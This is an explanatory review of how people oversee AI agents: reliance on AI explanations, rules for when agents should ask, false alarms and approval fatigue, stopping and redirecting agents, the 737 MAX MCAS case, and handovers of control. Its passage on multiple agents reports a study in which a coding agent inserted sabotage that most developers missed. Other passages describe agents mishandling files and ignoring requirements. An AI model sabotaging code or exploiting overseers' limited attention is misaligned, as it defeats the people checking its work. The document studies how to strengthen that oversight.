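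The explanation was also a poor second opinion. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they used the same model that had produced the answers and instructed it to justify whatever answer it received. The model still sometimes gave reasons against a wrong answer. An AI instructed to look for faults might have helped more.

The search program chose passages that shared words with the answer, so it could miss a paragraph that contradicted a wrong answer or supported a right one. Missing support may be why people with passages rejected about 16% of the right answers. When an answer combined information from several parts of an article, people with the full text were significantly more accurate than those with explanations.

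In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) found no such harm from explanations. They asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. People could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Overall, people used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, with no significant difference between the groups.

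The results probably differ because everyone in this experiment could open two evidence documents in the same window, so the explanation added to the evidence, whereas in Irons and colleagues' experiment it replaced the article. The explanation still reduced how much people read in this experiment. Among those without one, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55 to 57% of those with one.

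Making evidence easy to reach seems to matter a lot. All but three of the 208 people opened some evidence, whereas Warren and colleagues report that only 10 to 28% of people in earlier studies clicked on links to outside sources. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a related finding that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong ones. But Warren and colleagues' participants could reject a verdict without doing the extra research themselves. Busy overseers who have to do that research may be less willing to reject one.

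Long agent tasks are harder to check than single answers. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors in long lists of an agent's steps, and that summarising the steps could hide errors. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) notes that an interface designed to help people find errors increased their confidence more than their accuracy. Designers should therefore measure how many planted errors people find instead of asking whether a display makes them feel better informed.

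### When the overseer knows less than the AI

People increasingly have to check work they could not have done themselves. Their h in the formula for team accuracy is low, so rejecting a wrong answer does not give them the right one. But they may still know things the AI does not, such as what the work is for, what changed last week, or what a customer was promised.

Knowing what the work has to achieve makes failures easier to recognise. Zhao and colleagues had another AI read the first part of each agent's run and judge whether the run was already beyond recovery. It identified 18% of the runs that were beyond recovery when it knew only the task's name, and 29% when it also knew the main requirements. For runs in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the figure rose from 3% to 22%. Even when it knew the requirements, the AI missed most of the failures. Because the study tested an AI,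 it is only indirect evidence about people.

A good display for a less expert overseer turns a technical question into one they can answer. The manager of a small charity may not be able to tell whether an AI has applied tax law correctly. But if the display shows that the calculation used last year's accounts and assumed that the charity has one shop, the manager can see that both are wrong. They could still miss a mistake in how the AI applied the law.

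Overseers with less expertise may also judge evidence by how it looks. Warren and colleagues deliberately left out the sources' names, and some participants took statistics as a sign of credibility. One said they usually sided with the AI when the evidence contained "actual numbers". Irons and colleagues suggest giving people a case for and against each answer. In earlier experiments, this reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it.

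When overseers can't settle a question themselves, a display can still alert them to get help before the AI acts. If two independent systems calculate different doses of a drug, a nurse may not know which is right but can hold the dose and call a pharmacist. If both systems rely on the same wrong weight in the patient's record, their doses will agree, and the nurse will catch the error only by looking at the patient or weighing them again.

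## When to interrupt a person and when to stay silent

A display that compares an agent's file with the live shop page helps catch a wrong price only if the overseer looks at the display. Overseers have other work, and an agent that asks for their attention takes it away from that work. Klein and colleagues note that people can generally give full conscious attention to only one thing at a time, and that a badly timed request can itself cause an error. For example, pilots have left out critical steps after air traffic controllers asked them for information in the middle of a checklist, and such interruptions have contributed to aviation accidents.

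Good colleagues find out whether someone is free before they interrupt. Mission controllers at NASA's Johnson Space Center did this by listening to each other's voice loops, the audio channels on which each team talked, and could wait if a colleague was dealing with something more urgent. A coding agent in a terminal usually can't tell what its overseer is doing, so it asks its questions as soon as they come up.

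### Four kinds of coordination cost

Klein and colleagues list four kinds of coordination cost. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who run several coding agents at once, and their accounts include examples of most of them:

- **Waiting.** One party cannot continue until the other has done something. Developers sometimes discovered that an agent had stopped to ask a question and nobody had answered. One called this "wasting my agent's time".
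- **Communicating.** Handing over work takes effort. One developer gave each new session the specification, the earlier state of the project, the plan and a record of the work already done.
- **Redirecting.** Work continues in the old direction until everyone has heard about a change. If an overseer renames a database field and tells two of three agents, the third will keep writing code for the old name.
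- **Diagnosing.** A fault is harder to trace when several parties could have caused it. One developer let agents do overlapping work on the same code, and spent more time reconciling the differences than it would have taken to do the tasks in sequence.

An agent that never reports anything saves its overseer reading time. But misunderstandings then have longer to spread, and the overseer has to do more work to diagnose them and redirect the agent.

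### Silent until the limit

An autopilot that silently corrects for ice on one wing is an extreme case of keeping communication to a minimum. When it reaches the limit of what it can correct, it suddenly hands control to the crew, who must steady the aircraft and work out what is wrong at the same time. Klein and colleagues call this a "bumpy transfer of control". The same thing can happen when an engine slowly loses power.

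No single level of autopilot correction is right for triggering an alarm in every situation. Suppose slow icing uses up two percentage points of the autopilot's range each minute and fast icing uses up 20. An alarm at 90% of that range gives the crew five minutes' warning of the limit in slow icing and 30 seconds in fast icing. An alarm at 40% gives them 30 minutes or three minutes, but ordinary turbulence may also set it off several times in a flight, and the crew will learn to ignore it.

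Some designers have added a sound that plays whenever the automation is active, but Klein and colleagues report that users usually remove it as a nuisance. Sarter and her colleagues had more success with signals that pilots could feel. These signals did not disrupt other tasks, and pilots could stay aware of the automation's activity while giving their full attention only to changes that were unusual for the situation.

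An AI agent's rule for when to report failures needs to take account of how much harm an error would do. If the rule is simply to report after ten failed attempts, ten may be too few to matter when the agent is downloading a file over a poor connection, and far too many when each attempt sends an email to a customer.

### A rule for asking

Four quantities determine whether a question is worth asking. Let p be the chance that the agent is about to make an error, d the chance that the person would catch it if asked, L the loss if nobody catches it, and c the cost of interrupting. The agent should ask when:

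p × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that asking prevents. The right side is the burden every interruption places on the person, whether or not there was an error to catch.

In an invented example, an error would waste 60 minutes of work, and each interruption costs the overseer three minutes.

| Situation | p | d | Average saving from asking | Worth three minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
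| Doubtful step | 10% | 80% | 4.8 minutes | Yes |
| Routine step | 3% | 80% | 1.44 minutes | No |
| Doubtful step, after constant requests | 10% | 40% | 2.4 minutes | No |

In the last row, the overseer is half as likely to notice the error because they have already answered so many questions. The step is as risky as before, but asking about it is no longer worth the interruption. Unnecessary questions therefore waste the overseer's time and also make the necessary questions less useful.

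This kind of calculation goes back to work on mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the software can take the next step. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

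Horvitz compared the expected value of acting with that of not acting. The two are equal at a threshold probability, p\*, which depends on what the user loses from unwanted help and gains from wanted help:

p\* = loss if unwanted ÷ (loss if unwanted + gain if wanted)

The asking rule is a special case in which an unnecessary question loses c and a question about a real error gains dL − c on average. The agent should therefore ask when the chance of error is above p\* = c/(dL). In the example, this threshold is 6.25%, and it rises to 12.5% once constant requests have halved d.

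The threshold falls sharply as the stakes rise. If a mistaken deletion would take two working days (960 minutes) to repair, the agent should ask even when the chance of error is only 0.4%. The threshold also depends on timing. If the agent can hold a question until the overseer finishes another task, so that the interruption takes one minute instead of three, the threshold falls from 6.25% to about 2%, and the routine step in the table becomes worth asking about.

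Horvitz also recommended doing less when the user's goal is uncertain. When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user choose the day. An AI agent unsure whether to send an email could similarly draft it and continue with the rest of its task.

The rule depends on accurate estimates, and an agent's confidence can be badly wrong, as it was when GPT-4.1 chose the wrong puzzle pieces. When the agent has no sign of an error, a developer could estimate p from how often agents have got similar steps wrong. The loss is often easier to judge than the probability, which is a reason to require approval for irreversible actions that could cause large losses, however confident the agent is.

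### How often to check a long task

The rule treats each decision separately, but in a long task an early error can spoil everything after it. Suppose a task has 20 steps of one minute each, every step has a 5% chance of going wrong, and the agent has to redo everything from the first error onwards. If the overseer checks only at the end, the agent will have to redo about eight minutes of work on average. Adding a check halfway through reduces this to just under five minutes, and adding two more, so that there is a check every five steps, reduces it to just under three. If each check takes two minutes, the halfway check is worth making because it saves about three minutes, but the next two would take four minutes and save only about two. This simplified calculation assumes that the agent makes no new errors while redoing the work.

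In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a fuller version of this calculation for agents that operate a computer. They first watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes in tasks such as booking travel. People typically looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, searched the history from the beginning, told the agent how to fix the first error, and waited for it to redo the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. They did not want to check everything either, and one said they would rather do the task themselves.

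The researchers' model finds the schedule of checks that takes the least time, based on how long each of these stages takes and how likely the agent is to get each step right. They tested it with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks reduced completion time by 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

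The model assumes that a person who checks will always notice an error (d = 1). But in the first study, people failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials, even though they had little else to do. In two of these trials, the agent had booked a hotel that was slightly too expensive but better connected, and people could not say whether that was wrong. When d is lower, each check is less useful, and if a schedule relies on one check to clear all earlier steps, an error missed at that check could remain undetected.

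### False alarms and misses

A system that decides when to speak can raise a false alarm, or it can miss a real problem and stay silent. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguished two corresponding responses, compliance and reliance. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, by Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, defines compliance as the tendency to do what an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency to hold back as long as there is no alert. Reliance here means trusting the system's silence, which is narrower than relying on an AI's answers.

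In principle, false alarms should make people doubt only a system's warnings, and missed events should make them doubt only its silence. If a smoke alarm often goes off when someone makes toast but has never missed a fire, the household has reason to doubt it when it sounds but can still sleep soundly when it is quiet.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found that people's compliance with an aid's alarms and their reliance on its silence are not independent. In the study, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no help, and the rest had an aid that announced failures aloud. Two of the aids were imperfect. Each was right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

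| Aid | Failures announced | False alarms | How well students told failures from normal readings (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 2.61 |

Students whose aid gave false alarms did worst, significantly worse than with no aid. Even before any alarm, they steered worse than students with the perfect aid. Their aid never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until the aid alerted them, but they seem to have kept checking it. The false alarms had made them trust the aid less, both when it alerted them and when it was silent. Misses appeared to affect trust only when the aid was silent.

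Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes during simulated drone flights in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms in that experiment drew pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other tasks.

AI agents may need to speak up more often than this experiment suggests. The students could read the gauge themselves, and those with the miss-prone aid caught about 95% of the failures it missed. An overseer cannot watch hundreds of an agent's actions as closely as one gauge, so a miss is more likely to go unnoticed. The experiment was also small, with about eight students in each group, and failures were far more common than in most real work.

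When real problems are rare, even a good detector gives mostly false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for an automated check on commands from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A fast first stage flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of the harmful ones in a set of real cases. A slower second stage rechecks the flagged actions, and together the two stages flag only 0.4% of harmless actions but miss 17% of harmful ones.

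Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a person reviews every alert from 10,000 actions. The first stage alone would give them about 850 false alarms and nine real problems. Both stages together would give them about 40 false alarms and eight real problems. Using both stages misses more harmful actions, but the person would probably still stop more of them, because one alert in six would be real instead of one in 92. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases.

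### What people do with approval requests

Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that approving these actions is a separate burden from reviewing the code, because their effects may never appear in the finished code. For example, if an agent deletes a folder, a reviewer won't find a faulty line that shows it.

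Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to run a command. Most commands are probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users approve without looking. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. They can compare a plan with what they want, and plans come up less often than command requests.

Anthropic also tested directly whether people notice a dangerous request. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

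This drop is larger than the halving in the invented example, and it changes which requests are worth making. If a request takes five seconds to answer and an error would waste an hour, asking is worthwhile when p is above 0.8%, given a 17% chance of catching the error. With a 5% chance, p has to be above 2.8%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Those who saw more requests may also have already been faster, less careful workers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with the automated check. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

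*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the request contained too little information for the user to judge it. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

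*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that a person may need information from outside a requested action to judge it. For example, copying a customer list to a shared folder may be harmless unless an earlier step has made the folder public. A better request would therefore describe the consequence: "This will make 4,000 customers' addresses public."

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The figures are consistent with that interpretation, but they don't measure how many harmful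 actions finished before anyone stepped in.

People most often interrupted Claude Code to give it missing technical information or correct it, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that it may not have been stopping at the right moments.

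These results support treating a person's attention as a limited resource. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires and shows that asking about more actions can make a system less safe. Suppose an agent is about to take 200 actions, ten of them harmful. If the system asks about 20 actions, including eight of the harmful ones, and the person catches 80% of those, about six are prevented. If it asks about all 200 and the person's attention falls so far that they catch only 20%, two are prevented. The paper did not include a study of people, but the fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers makes its main assumption plausible.

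Overseers can save some of that budget by deciding common cases in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) has people without a software background write rules about everyday consequences, such as spending money, sending messages or deleting things. Each rule allows an action, blocks it, or has the agent ask.

If Claude Code's automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. Repeated blocks are a sign of difficulty, like an autopilot's growing correction, and the user is alerted before the agent has run out of things to try. But these thresholds are also fixed, so the agent will sometimes interrupt too early or too late.

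### One person and several agents

Someone overseeing several agents has to divide their attention among them. The 14 developers studied by Long and colleagues most often ran three sessions at once, and all of them described extra work coordinating and monitoring them. They said they most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, both of which needed an immediate response. An agent waiting for an answer looks much like one working quietly, especially in a small window at the edge of the screen.

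A person cannot read everything that coding agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements in which one agent produced text six to nine times as fast as an average adult reads. Three agents would produce it about 20 to 26 times as fast.

Even brief questions can add up to more time than the overseer has. If each agent needs three minutes of attention in every 12, three agents take up nine of those minutes. Five would need 15, so unanswered questions would pile up and the agents would spend more and more time waiting. Switching between agents makes this worse because the overseer has to remember what each one was doing. One developer could not recall what they had told an agent by the time they returned to it.

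When one person oversees several agents, the asking rule must also account for what the overseer might miss in one agent's work while answering another. Software that collects the questions should rank them by p × d × L divided by the time each takes to answer, with the highest first. A question about deleting a shared folder should come before one about the colour of a button, even if the second has waited longer.

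Long and colleagues built a tool, ParallelPilot, that does part of this. It warns when two tasks will change the same file, keeps a summary of each session, and shows every agent on one screen, with a blinking yellow card for any that needs an answer. In an experiment with 16 developers, people completed coding tasks at a 63% higher rate with the tool and supervised one more agent at their busiest. Fourteen preferred it to their usual setup. But although the tool showed them where to look, they still had to understand the code themselves, and they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

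A clear warning doesn't guarantee that people will act on it. In a study of more than 100 developers that Long and colleagues cite, 94% failed to notice when a coding agent inserted sabotage. When a monitor warned them, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and some said they had not thought much about the alert.

Some developers already supervise agents more closely when a mistake could do more harm. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them only when necessary. When Claude Code reviews another team's work for him, he goes back to approving each review before it goes out, because a mistake would affect people who had no say in letting the agent run.

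## Redirecting, stopping and taking over from an AI

An overseer who notices in time that an agent is going wrong still has to be able to change what it does. *Policy-Based Coordination in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) includes both assessing and modifying the other party's actions in directability. Assessment matters because stopping a machine without knowing what it has already done can make things worse.

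### Seven ways to direct an agent

An agent installing a new version of an online shop on ten servers might first convert the shop's database to a new format, then update the servers one at a time. The overseer can direct it in seven ways, each of which can fail.

| Form of direction | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits beforehand | No changes to live servers during office hours | Nobody thought of the limit that was needed |
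| Correcting a step | "Skip server 4, which is under repair" | The agent obeys once and later updates server 4 anyway |
| Changing the goal | "Fix the payment fault first" | A process the agent started earlier carries on with the release |
| Pausing | Hold after server 6 and keep the plan | The plan is out of date when work resumes |
| Stopping | End the task now | The work is left half done |
| Undoing | Restore the old version and the old database | Orders placed since the last backup disappear |
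| Taking over | The overseer updates the remaining servers | The overseer doesn't know which servers are finished |

If the old version of the shop cannot read the new database, stopping or pausing the agent after six servers leaves the other four broken. If customers are spread evenly across the servers, 40% of customers will see errors until someone finishes or reverses the job. The agent could have avoided this by keeping a working copy of the database in each format until the last server was ready, which would have made it safe to stop at any point. It should also save irreversible steps, such as emailing customers about the new version, for the end.

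Another problem is how long a correction lasts. Bradshaw and colleagues list four ways people coordinate: they agree on something directly, follow a convention from outside the task, follow a precedent from earlier in the work, or take the next step that the state of the work makes obvious. A person who tells a colleague to skip server 4 expects the instruction to become a precedent. AI systems don't always treat it as one. In the GPT-4.1 puzzle study, one person had to make the same correction in two consecutive puzzles. An overseer can avoid relying on precedent by adding important corrections to the written rules for every later task.

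Johnson and colleagues count not only commands as direction, but also suggestions, warnings and any information that someone offers expecting it to change what the other party does. They also want direction to work both ways, so an agent that tells its overseer "server 7 is nearly out of memory" is directing the overseer.

### A stop switch that worked and was not enough

The Boeing 737 MAX had a switch to stop the software that brought down two aircraft. In the second accident, the pilots apparently used it, and it worked as designed for more than two and a half minutes.

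The software, called MCAS, pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser so that the aircraft holds its attitude without them pushing or pulling on the control column. They could interrupt or reverse MCAS with electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the faulty sensor still indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds after they released the switches. They could also disconnect the automatic trim with two cutout switches, but these disconnected the pilots' own electric trim as well, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. This left the pilots with only a hand-operated wheel to move the stabiliser (Aviation Week, *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis*).

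BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, a summary of the Ethiopian investigation with comments by French investigators, gives the recorded stabiliser positions on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. A lower number means more nose-down trim.

| Moment | Stabiliser position |
|---|---|
| Before MCAS first acted | 4.6 |
| After its first command, which lasted nine seconds | 2.1 |
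| When the crew moved the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| After its last command | 1.0 |

The first command had moved the stabiliser by 2.5 units. The crew's electric trim reversed the second command but very little of the first, so 2.3 units of that first movement remained when they cut the power. The next automatic command had no effect on the stabiliser, but the captain was still pulling on the column with a force of about 80 pounds (36 kg) to keep the aircraft roughly level.

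The engines also remained at take-off thrust. As the aircraft accelerated beyond its maximum permitted speed, the forces on the column and the trim wheel grew until the crew could no longer manage them. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the cutout switches were back in their normal position. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

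A different Lion Air crew had survived the same kind of fault in October 2018, on the flight before the first accident. They reversed several of the automatic commands with electric trim, then used the cutout switches. When the captain turned the power back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut it off again, and the crew trimmed by hand until they landed. Their task was probably easier because they had reversed more of the automatic trim before they stopped the software, though the NTSB doesn't give the stabiliser's position at that moment.

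On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command with electric trim until the last few, which they only partly reversed. Each trim input addressed only one command, and the crew needed a correction that would last.

Investigators disagree about how much responsibility the Ethiopian crew bore. The Ethiopian report lists only MCAS as the probable cause. BEA accepts that MCAS contributed but argues that the crew's actions did too, especially before MCAS first acted. The captain repeatedly tried to engage the autopilot when the procedure was to disconnect it, did not reduce thrust, and used too little electric trim. The first officer had only 300 hours of flying experience. This criticism strengthens the case against relying on a stop switch. If BEA is right, after cutting off the software, the crew still had to reverse its effects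 and slow the aircraft, under stress and with several alarms going off.

After the first accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a flight manual change telling pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Ethiopian Airlines distributed the information through a document system that, according to BEA, gave the airline no way to confirm that crews had read and understood it.

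In its later review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed safety issues including MCAS's use of a single sensor, its repeated commands, and how far it could move the stabiliser. Fixing any of these would have limited the software before a pilot had to reach for a switch.

### Limits that the agent cannot lift

Limits set beforehand work best when the agent cannot remove them, as with policies that separate software enforces. KAoS, a system that Bradshaw and colleagues built to enforce such policies, has two basic kinds. Authorisations permit or forbid an action, while obligations require an action when something happens, or waive that requirement.

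In the online shop, an authorisation might let the agent update test servers but forbid it to change the live database. An obligation might require it to alert the overseer if more than 2% of payments fail, and a waiver could cancel that obligation during planned maintenance. Obligations are easy to overlook because people usually think of limits as prohibitions, but an agent that breaks no prohibition can still do harm by failing to report a problem.

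Policies can contradict each other. If one requires the agent to restore the old version when payments fail, and another forbids any change to live servers during office hours, the agent cannot obey both when payments fail at noon. KAoS includes tools that use formal logic to find and resolve such conflicts, but someone still has to decide which policy takes precedence, preferably before the release.

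People can match these limits to an agent's competence, but a short record of success is weak evidence of it. If an agent has completed *n* similar tasks without a serious error, its rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 30 clean releases on test servers, it might still fail one time in ten. That may be acceptable where a failure wastes ten minutes, but not on the live shop. Lowering that upper limit to one in 100 would take about 300 clean releases.

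The calculation also assumes that the next task resembles the earlier ones and that the agent hasn't changed. An update to the agent's model weakens both assumptions, as it did for the players whose AI began to fail on objects it used to get right. It would be sensible to tighten an agent's permissions after an update and loosen them as evidence accumulates.

The 2004 paper argues for this approach and describes software that implements it, but doesn't test whether people with such policies catch or prevent more errors. The policies' advantage over written instructions is easier to establish, because an agent can ignore an instruction but can't change the live database without permission, as long as the software that checks permissions works.

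### Designing for interdependence

People can set limits only for problems they expect. For everything else, designers need to know in advance where a person and a machine will have to help each other. Johnson and colleagues developed coactive design to work this out step by step:

1. Break the task into steps and list the knowledge, skills and resources each step needs.
2. For each party that could perform a step, rate how well it can do so alone and how much the other could help.
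3. Choose which ways of sharing the step to support, then work out what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct.
4. Build something that meets those needs, and check whether it has changed the needs of any other step.

They use four ratings for the performer, which can be reliable, mostly reliable, partly able or unable. A supporting partner can make the work faster, make it more reliable, supply something essential, or not help at all. An analysis of the shop's release might look like this:

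| Step | Agent alone | Person's help | Person alone | Agent's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 3,000 tests | Reliable | None | Partly able | Essential |
| Choose the release time | Partly able | Essential | Reliable | Faster |
| Update the servers | Mostly reliable | More reliable | Mostly reliable | Faster |
| Confirm that customers can pay | Mostly reliable | More reliable | Reliable | Faster |

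The agent cannot choose the release time alone because it doesn't know that the shop's biggest sale starts on Friday. The design must therefore make it show how long the release will take, always ask for a time before starting, and wait for the answer.

Neither the person nor the agent is fully reliable at updating the servers, so the designer has a reason to let either of them do it and to let the other step in. To step in, the person must be able to observe which version each server is running and how many errors it is producing, and to predict which server comes next and whether the agent can still reverse its work. The person must also be able to pause the update between servers, restore a server, or take one over without ending the whole task.

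A person has nothing to add while the tests run, so the design doesn't need to let them intervene in each test. Johnson and colleagues stress that the aim is to provide enough observability, predictability and directability for the kinds of help the designer has chosen to support, not to maximise them. Too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

They illustrate the reasoning with a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis that could avoid obstacles but sometimes couldn't tell whether one was passable. It sent a person a picture of the obstacle with a question such as "Can I drive through?" and followed the answer. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. That default was reasonable because the help was optional. An agent about to delete a database should instead wait for an answer.

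### A robot that needed help half the time

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, the first phase of a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Twenty-six teams operated a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to cross mud, hills and debris, connect a hose to a tap, and get into a car and drive it. Each team attempted five versions of each task.

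The researchers' team, from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), finished first with 52 of 60 points. The next two teams scored 39 and 34. DARPA had restricted how much data teams could send, to encourage them to make their robots more autonomous. IHMC instead accepted a penalty for sending more data so that the operator could take part in the work.

The analysis helped the team decide what to build. A half-second delay prevented the operator from helping the robot keep its balance, so the team put a lot of effort into making its walking reliable. The operator could easily recognise the hose on video, so the team didn't write software to recognise it. Either the operator or the robot could position the robot's hand, but neither was fully reliable, so the team supported both options.

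The team added directability while trying to automate the grasp. They first recorded a successful grasp as a script for the robot to replay. This often failed, because the robot couldn't detect whether it was holding the hose and the operator had no chance to check. They then let the operator see each movement before the robot made it, but an operator who spotted a problem had to abandon the script and record a new one. In the final version, the operator could change, repeat or skip any movement.

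In the five hose tasks, the robot ran 50 scripts, and only half of them finished without the operator stepping in. On average, the operator paused the scripts nine times and made seven corrections per task. Eight scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time by trying again or using another approach.

The team also kept a control for moving each of the arm's joints separately, although the operator used an easier control for 99% of arm commands. The team judged that three of the five hose tasks would have failed without the other 1%. A company that removes a manual control because people rarely use it could be removing one they need in an emergency.

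The result doesn't show how much of the lead came from coactive design. No team tried the tasks both with and without the method, and IHMC may have had better engineers or walking software. The people who reported the result had also invented the method, though they say a creative designer could have come up with the same controls without it. The operator had one robot and a 30-minute limit, so the robot could have the operator's constant attention. An overseer with several agents and other work could not make seven corrections in every task. The record of individual failures and recoveries is better evidence than the final score, because it shows how the operator's ability to step in changed what happened.

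### The argument over levels of automation

Engineers have more often used a scale to describe how people and machines divide work. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known version in 1978, after studying underwater robots. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 5, it acts if the person approves, and at level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto an action before taking it. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

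Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, argue that such scales are a poor basis for designing a team. They point out that "autonomy" combines two properties, self-sufficiency and self-directedness. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a task without help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it cleans a room. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, which a Mars rover largely lacked because engineers controlled it tightly. A machine that can do every part of a task but waits for a person's order before each one might sit in the middle of such a scale, even though it is entirely self-sufficient and not at all self-directed.

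The levels may not even run from less machine control to more. A computer that only suggests options may have more influence over a decision than one that chooses between them, if the person has no other way to find out what the options are.

A level of automation also leaves out most of what a person needs in order to intervene. In the original description of level 6, the computer informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", but the accompanying list of functions doesn't include one for stopping it. Two coding agents could both be at level 5 because both wait for approval. If one shows which customers an action will affect and the other shows only "Proceed?", an overseer could catch a mistake only with the first.

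Defenders of the scale can reply that much of this criticism concerns how people have used it. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their levels for a single decision, not for a whole job, and their original three-page table listed the person's functions separately from the computer's. Most later authors reproduced only a short list. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. In 2000 he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Under this approach, an agent could collect error reports without asking anyone but need approval to change a server.

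That version avoids assigning a single level to a complex system, but Johnson and colleagues say it still ignores how the functions depend on each other. If the agent filters the error reports before the overseer sees them, the overseer's approval may be worth little. A level is still a convenient way to state who has the authority to act, and a company could write it into a policy, but it doesn't establish whether the person with that authority will have the information, time and controls to use it.

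### How to hand over control

Taking over is the most demanding form of direction, because the person has to understand the situation and then do the work. In the icing case, the automation gave no sign of its difficulties until it disengaged. A handover therefore has to include a warning, a description of the current state, a list of open problems, and enough time for the person to recover.

A warning has to stand out from everything else that is going wrong. On the Ethiopian flight, one false reading made the control column shake, turned on a general caution light, and triggered two messages, one saying that the speed readings disagreed and the other that the altitude readings did. BEA concludes that the crew most probably never saw the two messages. NTSB draws a parallel with Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. French investigators found that a succession of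 failure messages had not helped that crew work out that the speed sensors were blocked or find the right procedure. A good warning would therefore name the likely common cause and the most urgent action. An AI agent whose database connection fails should report the lost connection, not the 40 errors it caused.

A person taking over also needs to know what other automation is still doing. Shortly after take-off, the Ethiopian captain managed to engage the autopilot. Because of the false data, the autopilot began to accelerate the aircraft towards a speed above its limit and put it into a descent. When the autopilot disconnected after 33 seconds, the crew regained control of only part of the aircraft, because a separate system still held the engines at take-off thrust. BEA thinks it highly probable that the crew did not realise this. Similarly, an overseer who stops an agent may not realise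 that a process the agent scheduled earlier is still running.

The account of open problems should include any remedy that has already worked. According to the NTSB, after the Lion Air crew survived the fault, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The next crew also needed to know that the aircraft had kept trimming itself nose-down and that the cutout switches had stopped it. An agent handing over a failed release should likewise report what it has tried, what happened each time, and which explanations it has ruled out.

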